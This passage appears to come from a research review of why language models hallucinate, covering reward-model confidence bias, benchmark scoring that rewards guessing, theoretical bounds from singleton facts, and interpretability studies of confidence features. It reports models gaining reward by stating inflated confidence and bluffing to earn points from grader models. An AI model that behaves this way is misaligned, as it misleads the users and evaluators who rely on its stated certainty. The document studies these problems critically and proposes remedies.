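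Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the reward models directly. They took answers from a standard test for reward models and gave the models two copies of each, one with a high confidence score drawn at random from 7 to 10 and one with a low score drawn from 0 to 3. The two reward models they examined in most detail consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer.

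In another version, the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one. The reward models then chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. If developers used such a reward model to train an assistant that states its confidence, the assistant could gain reward by stating a higher number.

Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants with their earlier versions, which had been trained to imitate sample answers but not yet trained on preferences. On a test of common-sense questions, the earlier versions' stated confidence scores varied fairly widely. After preference training, most scores were near the top of the scale.

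These findings are consistent, but they come from separate experiments, and the evidence that human raters taught reward models to prefer high confidence scores is weaker than it looks. According to Leng and colleagues, the pairs of answers used to train reward models seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned directly from raters that 9 is better than 2. They may have generalised from a preference for assertive wording. But a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may also have learned to prefer high scores during pretraining, from text in which high scores are associated with good things. In that case, human text would be part of the cause of the overconfidence.

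If the preference does come from raters, it is a second way for a model to inherit a human bias. The Salt Lake City forecasters are a similar case, since they may have overstated the chance of rain because of how the public would react. This bias comes from readers, so it could make an assistant overconfident even if every author had been completely candid. Developers also have more control over it. They can't rewrite most of what people have published, but they can give raters new instructions, have them check facts, or correct the reward model. A later section discusses how well such corrections work.

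### Tests that reward guessing

The other way is through the tests that developers use to compare models. The first section gave the break-even point for a test that awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above 0, and so better than abstaining, only if

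*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table shows the threshold for four penalties, along with the average score from giving an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score at a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know." A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that always says "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy on any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as some answer might be right.

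Exams for people have the same problem, and some deduct points for wrong answers to address it. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The formula gives a threshold of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance of guessing right at random. The penalty therefore removed the benefit of blind guessing, but a student who could rule out even one option still did better on average by guessing. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which OpenAI released, lists other exams that penalise errors or used to, including India's JEE and NEET.

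To find out how common such penalties are in AI, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine of them score each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix bugs in real software. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for a faulty fix as for admitting that it can't fix the bug.

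The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so a model can gain points by bluffing.

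Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests reward models for not guessing. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information. But developers use several of the ten to advertise new models, so the survey is probably representative of the scores that receive the most attention.

The effect of these scores on the models is less clear. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for them at every stage, when they choose training data, model designs and algorithms. That seems likely, but they don't measure it. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and their argument places some of the responsibility on tests that the whole industry uses. The incentive to guess is more direct when reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. In the experiment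 by Kang and colleagues described earlier, a small model learned to guess when abstaining was penalised as much as a wrong answer, and to abstain when abstaining carried no penalty.

### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring rule would make a remedy for hallucination more attractive to developers. In February 2026, they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored each model with and without the consistency check from the first section, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict.

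They used the questions in two forms, plain and with an open rubric that gave part credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. For example, giving half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions as deducting one point for a wrong answer. The table gives the average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Plain questions, no penalty | Plain questions, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
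| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. GPT-5 falls from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. Under the open rubric, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Judging from the plain-question scores, the check cuts GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to about 14% of all questions, while its right answers fall by 7 percentage points.

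The check also raises every score when the researchers apply the penalty without telling the model (middle column). So the penalty makes the check worthwhile whether or not the model is told about it. Even without the check, stating the penalty raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models adjust how often they abstain. Some of their overconfidence on plain questions therefore depends on what they have been told about the penalty for a mistake.

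Claude Opus 4.5 answered more often when the rubric said that wrong answers carried no penalty, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. On the plain questions, it had declined to answer about a third of the time, and some of the answers it withheld would have been right.

Kalai and colleagues report that the remedy also helps slightly under an open rubric with no penalty, where GPT-5's score rises from 0.50 to 0.51. But abstaining is pointless under this rubric, and they replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The result therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

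The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. In the first section's comparison on plain SimpleQA questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but wrong far more often. Any penalty above about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini scores −0.56. If the question tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher even without a penalty.

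The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject one remedy, and that a penalty for errors would give them a reason to adopt it. Because it didn't retrain any models, it doesn't show that benchmarks made these four models overconfident, or that new scoring rules would reduce hallucination. To test these claims, researchers would have to train two groups of copies of the same base model, rewarding one group for accuracy alone and the other under open rubrics, and keep everything else the same.

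They would also have to test both groups on questions that state no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model trained under open rubrics might learn to abstain when a question states a penalty, but still guess when a user asks for a stranger's birthday without stating one.

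## Would models hallucinate even if their text were true and humble?

A model pretrained only on true statements by writers who admit what they don't know couldn't learn overconfidence from them, but it could still hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that true text is not enough to prevent hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to text that includes statements like "I don't know."

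### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's argument is about what they call arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. For example, a model can't work out from anything else that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, so it can only learn this from a text that mentions it. By contrast, an inequality such as 17 < 252,395 is systematic, because a model that has learned the rules can check it without having seen it before.

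They make the conditions as favourable to the model as they can. All the training text is true, the world doesn't change, each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and no prompt misleads the model. They also assume that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

We can estimate how often a new document will contain a fact that the training text lacks, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 posts each describe a lunch that no other post mentions. If we remove one post at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the remaining posts mentions its lunch. A new post resembles the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of describing a lunch that the existing posts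 don't mention.

A calibrated model has to reproduce this share, so about 20% of the posts it generates should describe lunches that aren't in its training data. The model has no way to distinguish unfamiliar lunches that happened from those that didn't, and for each one that did, countless others didn't, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

For *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

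hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. Miscalibration here concerns whole statements rather than single words. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish too implausible to count as hallucination.

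Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated program that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It usually outputs a memorised fact, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a language model, but it shows that the lower bound on hallucination cannot be much higher in general.

The bound doesn't explain some familiar hallucinations. Models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. An important court decision is also likely to appear many times, so the invented citation in the lawyer's brief may have a similar cause.

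### Writing is harder than judging

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result by comparing the task of generating valid text with that of judging whether a given text is valid, which they call the "is-it-valid" problem. They show that a calibrated model that would do badly at judging must also make errors when it writes.

In the judging task, half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with each possible error equally likely. Any language model can act as a judge. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 then states:

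err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err(judge) is the share of test items the judge gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the source text made up of texts above the threshold and the same share of the model's output.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately:

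- **It accepts an error.** The model must give this error a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it takes up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the judge's test.
- **It rejects a valid text.** If the judge rejects many valid texts, a large share of the source text lies below the threshold. A calibrated model must put about the same share of its output there. But it gives each valid text below the threshold at most 1/|*E*|, or |*V*|/|*E*| for all of them together. The rest of its output below the threshold must consist of errors.

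The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible birthdays of someone the training data never mentions, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test items, so the judge gets 50% of the test wrong. Since δ is 0 here, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

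Pretraining tends to make δ small for the reason given earlier, that closing a gap of this kind lowers the loss.

The theorem also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. They give it two sentences to complete, one about a woman and one about a man, that both break off after "completely out of". The model can't use the start of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must get at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it learns from. Current models aren't limited to two words, but they process tokens instead of letters, which makes it harder to count the letters in a word.

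### What the bound allows for

Kalai and colleagues prove a version for arbitrary facts that includes questions and abstentions. Each question, such as someone's date of birth, has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers. For each question, the training text may contain correct answers, "I don't know" replies, or any mix of the two, but never a wrong answer. A singleton is a question that the text answers exactly once.

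With *N* training examples, Theorem 3 states that any training method will, with a probability of at least 99%, produce a model for which

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. Kalai and colleagues derive this from a slightly more general formula in the article's supplement.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per question, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the third term is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.015. The model's error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 0.18. The next table shows how this minimum changes with the amount of training data.

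| Training examples | Third term | Lowest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | No limit |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The minimum rises because I held the singleton rate at 20% in every row, and the estimate of what is missing becomes more reliable with more examples. In practice, a larger training set might well have a lower singleton rate.

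The supplement also describes a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the case with 100 million examples. The model memorises every answer in the training text. On questions the text never answered, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. So the lowest error rate for a calibrated model in this case is between about 18% and 20%.

In the proof of the lower bound, the birthdays missing from the training text can be drawn at random after training, because the model learns nothing about them and its output would be the same. A judge can then do no better than a coin flip on these dates, so it gets half of the items wrong. Theorem 1 doubles the judge's error rate to get the lower bound on the model's error rate, so the model must get nearly all the unseen answers wrong.

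Theorem 3 applies to humble text because it allows the text to contain any number of abstentions. Kalai and colleagues reject the conjecture that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would prevent most hallucination. As in the earlier birthday calculation, the model learns how often writers abstained, which isn't the same as how often it should abstain. More abstentions would lower the singleton rate only by replacing answers, which would leave fewer rare facts in the text for the model to learn.

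### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation between singletons and hallucination. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each training example listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some films more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated examples that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

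A hallucination rate of 50% is compatible with a singleton rate of 100%, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to what should happen when they changed each quantity, but didn't check it exactly.

They also fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and training sets with fewer singletons again led to less hallucination. They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a few training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it generated them more often and made up fewer new ones.

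But late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. Repetition also left the T5 model's accuracy at completing a given fact about the same, whereas ordinary training kept improving it slowly.

These results support the predicted relation, but only for small, old models and highly regular facts. The experiments tested a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, whom the journal lists as the reviewers. They were well placed to spot technical mistakes but had an interest in the outcome, so a replication on a larger model by an unconnected team would be valuable.

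### How a model can escape the bound

Both versions of the bound subtract miscalibration, so a model can avoid hallucinating if its output differs enough from its training text. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable. This fits OpenAI's position, described in the first section, that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

The example with a 20% singleton rate shows how far a model must depart from the text to avoid errors. Suppose a model matches the text on every question it has learned and always replies "I don't know" to the rest. It never states a false date, but about 20% of its output is abstentions where the text would have given an answer, so δ is about 0.2. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate gives about zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

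However, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026) study this question in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data, and hallucination as giving any probability to statements that the source of that data would never contain. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

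They prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Suppose a source contains at most a million facts, and there are a trillion possible statements outside the training data. One of their theorems then implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. If the model spreads its guesses widely, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on one guess, that guess is almost certainly false.

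Das and Srivastava conclude that a model in this framework can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training data. This conclusion assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add should assign a higher probability to 1,241 + 123 = 1,364 than to 1,241 + 123 = 1,365, even if neither appeared in its training data. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model continues to go beyond its training data.

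The main experiment used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced text that wasn't in the training data, the more often human and AI judges decided its output couldn't be a review. But the judges assessed whether the text resembled a review, not whether it was true.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

A model that recites its training data makes no errors in this framework, but it leaves out most of what it could have said. Another group of results concerns this trade-off in "languages", meaning sets of valid strings. A program receives more and more examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings, with no feedback on its output. Any string outside the language counts as a hallucination.

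Suppose a program has seen the examples 4, 8 and 20. The language could be the even numbers or the multiples of four. If the program produces only multiples of four, it will be right in both cases, but it will miss half of the language if the language is the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program can eventually stop making errors for any language on a list of candidates, even an infinite list. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how their program gives up breadth to keep its output valid as it collects more examples.

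Earlier programs could lose so much breadth that their output covered a share of the language approaching zero. Even an infinite output can be this sparse, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but their share of the even numbers approaches zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) describes a program that avoids this problem. It eventually makes no errors and still covers a share of the language above zero.

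For some collections of languages, a program must still accept some errors or cover less of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every level of breadth and every rate of hallucination, there is a collection that a program can handle at those levels but not at any stricter ones. These results assume unlimited examples and usually unlimited computing power. They don't give an error rate for any existing assistant, and a program that covers less of a language may still cover everything its users need.

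### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on calibration or rare facts. It represents the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. Suppose there are only three models, each of which answers three questions with a number:

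| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 7 | 1 | **5** |
| The "truth" | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The last row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions if a computer program can generate the list. A small change to the construction makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many questions.

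The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is some possible truth under which every model gives some wrong answers. In the example, the "truth" is defined as whatever makes the models wrong. The theorem doesn't show that the facts people ask about are like this. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argue that the result also applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this establishes only that a model will answer some questions wrongly, and people may never ask those questions.

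Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the proof but raises three objections to its interpretation. He argues that not every error is a hallucination, particularly in a world designed to make the model wrong. Real models also have limited input and output lengths, so the number of possible questions is finite, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. Finally, the definition of hallucination allows only one correct output per question, so it would normally count "I don't know" as a hallucination. The proof therefore doesn't rule out avoiding hallucination by abstaining.

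### Infinitely many errors can be negligible

Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, allow a question to have several acceptable answers. They prove a stronger impossibility result, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every language model wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they argue that this is less serious than it sounds, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability.

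For example, a model might be wrong on every question longer than a million words and right on all others. It would be wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but if only one question in a billion is that long, users would almost never get a wrong answer. According to Bowen Xu's summary, Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and suitable algorithms.

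A proof that the error rate approaches zero with unlimited data is compatible with the singleton bound, which applies to a training set of a given size. The practical question is how much data would be enough. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the dataset becomes. The singleton rate can still fall, because it is a share of all examples rather than of distinct items, but new one-off facts may keep appearing. The proof therefore gives little reassurance that a model trained today will get a stranger's birthday right.

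### A world that changes

Bowen Xu says that Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee requires the questions a model faces to resemble its training data. His own argument instead assumes an open world, in which new situations and tasks keep appearing and the past may be a poor guide to the future. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day the farmer kills it.

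He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and further training could correct the mistake. In false generalisation, it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. He considers false generalisation inevitable, because no finite experience can guarantee that a pattern will hold in every new case. He doesn't count outdated knowledge, such as naming a former capital as the current one, as hallucination.

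A model could avoid false generalisation by abstaining on everything new, but Xu rejects this remedy. A system that knows the rule *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* and the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being given the answer. A separate hallucination detector would not provide a guarantee either, because it would also have to generalise to new cases.

This is a good argument that perfect accuracy can't be guaranteed, but it applies equally to people and to every other system that learns from experience. It doesn't show how often a model must be wrong, or that a model must present its generalisations as certain. A model that expressed its uncertainty would still make mistakes, but fewer of them would be hallucinations.

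### What remains of the argument from human text

The singleton bound depends on how often each fact appears, not on who wrote it or how sure they sounded. The bound would be the same if infallible machines had written the same facts the same number of times. A calibrated base model would therefore hallucinate about rare facts even if the first step of the argument from human text were false.

The theorems don't rule out human overclaiming as a further cause. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination if the training text contains errors, and the theorems don't show how many of an actual model's false statements come from each source. But they weaken the claim that hallucination requires overconfident authors, and they make it doubtful that more candid text would bring the rate close to zero.

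The theorems offer much less support for the third step, that later training can't fully remove the problem. The singleton bound applies to models that remain calibrated to their training text, and assistants don't have to. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined to answer most of the plain SimpleQA questions, whereas a model that copied confident reference works would hardly ever decline. Assistants can also look up facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that their analysis supports consulting a database of facts while generating text, even one that contains only facts from the training data.

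An assistant that relies on memory alone can still escape the bound by abstaining, but to remain useful it has to abstain only on facts it hasn't learned. The theorems for arbitrary facts assume that a model can't tell which unseen statements are true, but they allow that it may know which facts it has seen.

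## Can a model tell what it does not know?

An assistant can give the birthdays it learned and abstain on the rest only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes them. If a model has such a signal but its answers don't reflect it, better training could fix that. Without such a signal, a model could avoid false answers only by also withholding a great many true ones.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

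Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. In their first method, a model answers a question and then labels its own answer true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true".

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonably good, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts first further improved its ratings of short answers, but helped less with longer ones, such as computer programs and worked maths solutions.

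The models did worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 examples didn't fix this. Judging one proposed answer seems to be easier for a model than rejecting every option.

The second method estimates whether the model knows the answer before it gives one. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. They then trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that were right. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

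They used AUROC to measure how well P(IK) separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question from the first group gets a higher P(IK) than one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
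| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could still predict which arithmetic questions it would get right, but it did little better than chance at predicting this for missing-word questions. On new types of question, its estimates of its chance of being right were poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Training on four types of question made it better at predicting which school maths questions it would get right, although these were still new to the model, but it became overconfident about them.

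A high P(IK) might just mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows.

### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described part of the mechanism that determines whether the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as an unfamiliar name. They then traced how these features affect each other and the model's output.

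When a user asks Claude a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default and pushes the model towards saying that it lacks the information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and Claude answers. Claude doesn't recognise the name "Michael Batkin", so the default stays in place and it declines to say what sport he plays.

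To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then claimed, fairly consistently, that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The known-name features may then switch off the default, and Claude makes up a plausible answer. For example, when the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

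So this model seems to treat familiarity with a name as a rough sign that it knows the fact. That works for unknown people and very famous ones, but is unreliable in between. For example, an actor's name may appear in thousands of training texts but her birthday in only one.

Claude's default of abstaining also seems to come from post-training rather than from imitation alone. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", much as a base model would.

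Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must contribute to the decision whether to answer.

### The same features in open models

Earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

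They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to known names of all four types and another to unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name feature was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-name feature for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model but tested their effects in the post-trained version, using 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model decline slightly less often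 and invent details about a non-existent player.

The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally use the name to retrieve associated facts, and strengthening the feature made them give the name less weight. The effects on refusals and recall were both weaker in the larger Gemma model, and the effects on refusals were also weaker in Llama.

Pretraining had therefore produced a signal that post-training could use. But the signal had little effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature on known names, the model still leaned towards "yes", but less strongly.

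Recognising a name doesn't require a model to inspect its own memory, either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the mechanism for recognising names appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about them. This may be why one can succeed when the other fails, as in the Karpathy example.

### Hedging copied from old books

A model trained only on classical Chinese text is a more extreme example of knowledge that doesn't show in a model's output. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) measured the model's perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model, on real and invented historical events. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented events. As training continued, this internal knowledge grew, but the model did not become better at expressing uncertainty.

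The model expressed uncertainty more often on questions it could answer correctly than on questions it couldn't. The proposed explanation is that classical writers hedged as a rhetorical convention, much as people on Stack Exchange write "I think" to be polite. The model seems to have learned to hedge where educated authors usually do, regardless of whether it could answer the question correctly.

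This is some of the best support for a version of the argument from human text. That version doesn't assume that human writers are overconfident, only that their hedges reflect their own manners and knowledge. But the evidence comes from a single unusual model with no post-training, and the comparison of events had just 92 examples.

### Components that raise stated confidence

AI assistants can be trained to state their confidence as a number, but the mechanism that produces the number may have little to do with whether the answer is true. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for that mechanism in two small assistants, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

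Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced the model's answer with the right one. They measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings, such as 90, over low ones, such as 10, in each version. Then they selected the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply reduced this preference.

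For these cases, they estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections, or less than 0.6%, were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high ratings. Cutting the top 3,000 removed 74% to 79% of that preference, depending on the model and question set. Most of the components responsible were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions.

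Further tests suggest that inserting the right answer lowered the model's confidence because it removed the model's own answer. Qwen had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Zhao and colleagues replaced that answer with substitutes such as "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (not an occupation). Across many questions, all these kinds of substitute reduced the model's preference for high confidence ratings by similar amounts. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

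However, this conclusion doesn't cover the cases in which the right answer raised the model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues analysed those separately, and the ten most important components in each analysis had none in common. Other parts of the model may therefore respond to whether an answer is true, even though the components that inflate confidence mostly don't.

### Better calibration without better judgment

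Zhao and colleagues then weakened the effect of the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. The table compares the best results with Platt scaling, a standard method that uses answers already marked right or wrong to convert each stated confidence into a more realistic number. The figures are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. (The "before" and Platt figures come from half of each question set.)

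| Model and question set | Before | Components weakened | Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, PopQA | 56.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 50.7 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 17.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 55.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 |

Weakening the components greatly improved calibration, but simple rescaling did better in all four cases. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat such methods, and the intervention helps show that these components cause overconfidence.

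Neither result means that the models became better at spotting their mistakes. Platt scaling normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The intervention can even make separation worse. On PopQA, strengthening it from 0.5 to 0.6 narrowed Llama's calibration gap from 6.3 to 2.0 points but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends on both calibration and separation, so the better-calibrated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

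All the models in this work, including a larger Qwen model that gave similar results, had been through post-training. So the components could have developed when the models learned to imitate human text, or later, when training rewarded confident answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing versions from before and after each stage of post-training, which would help show when the components developed.

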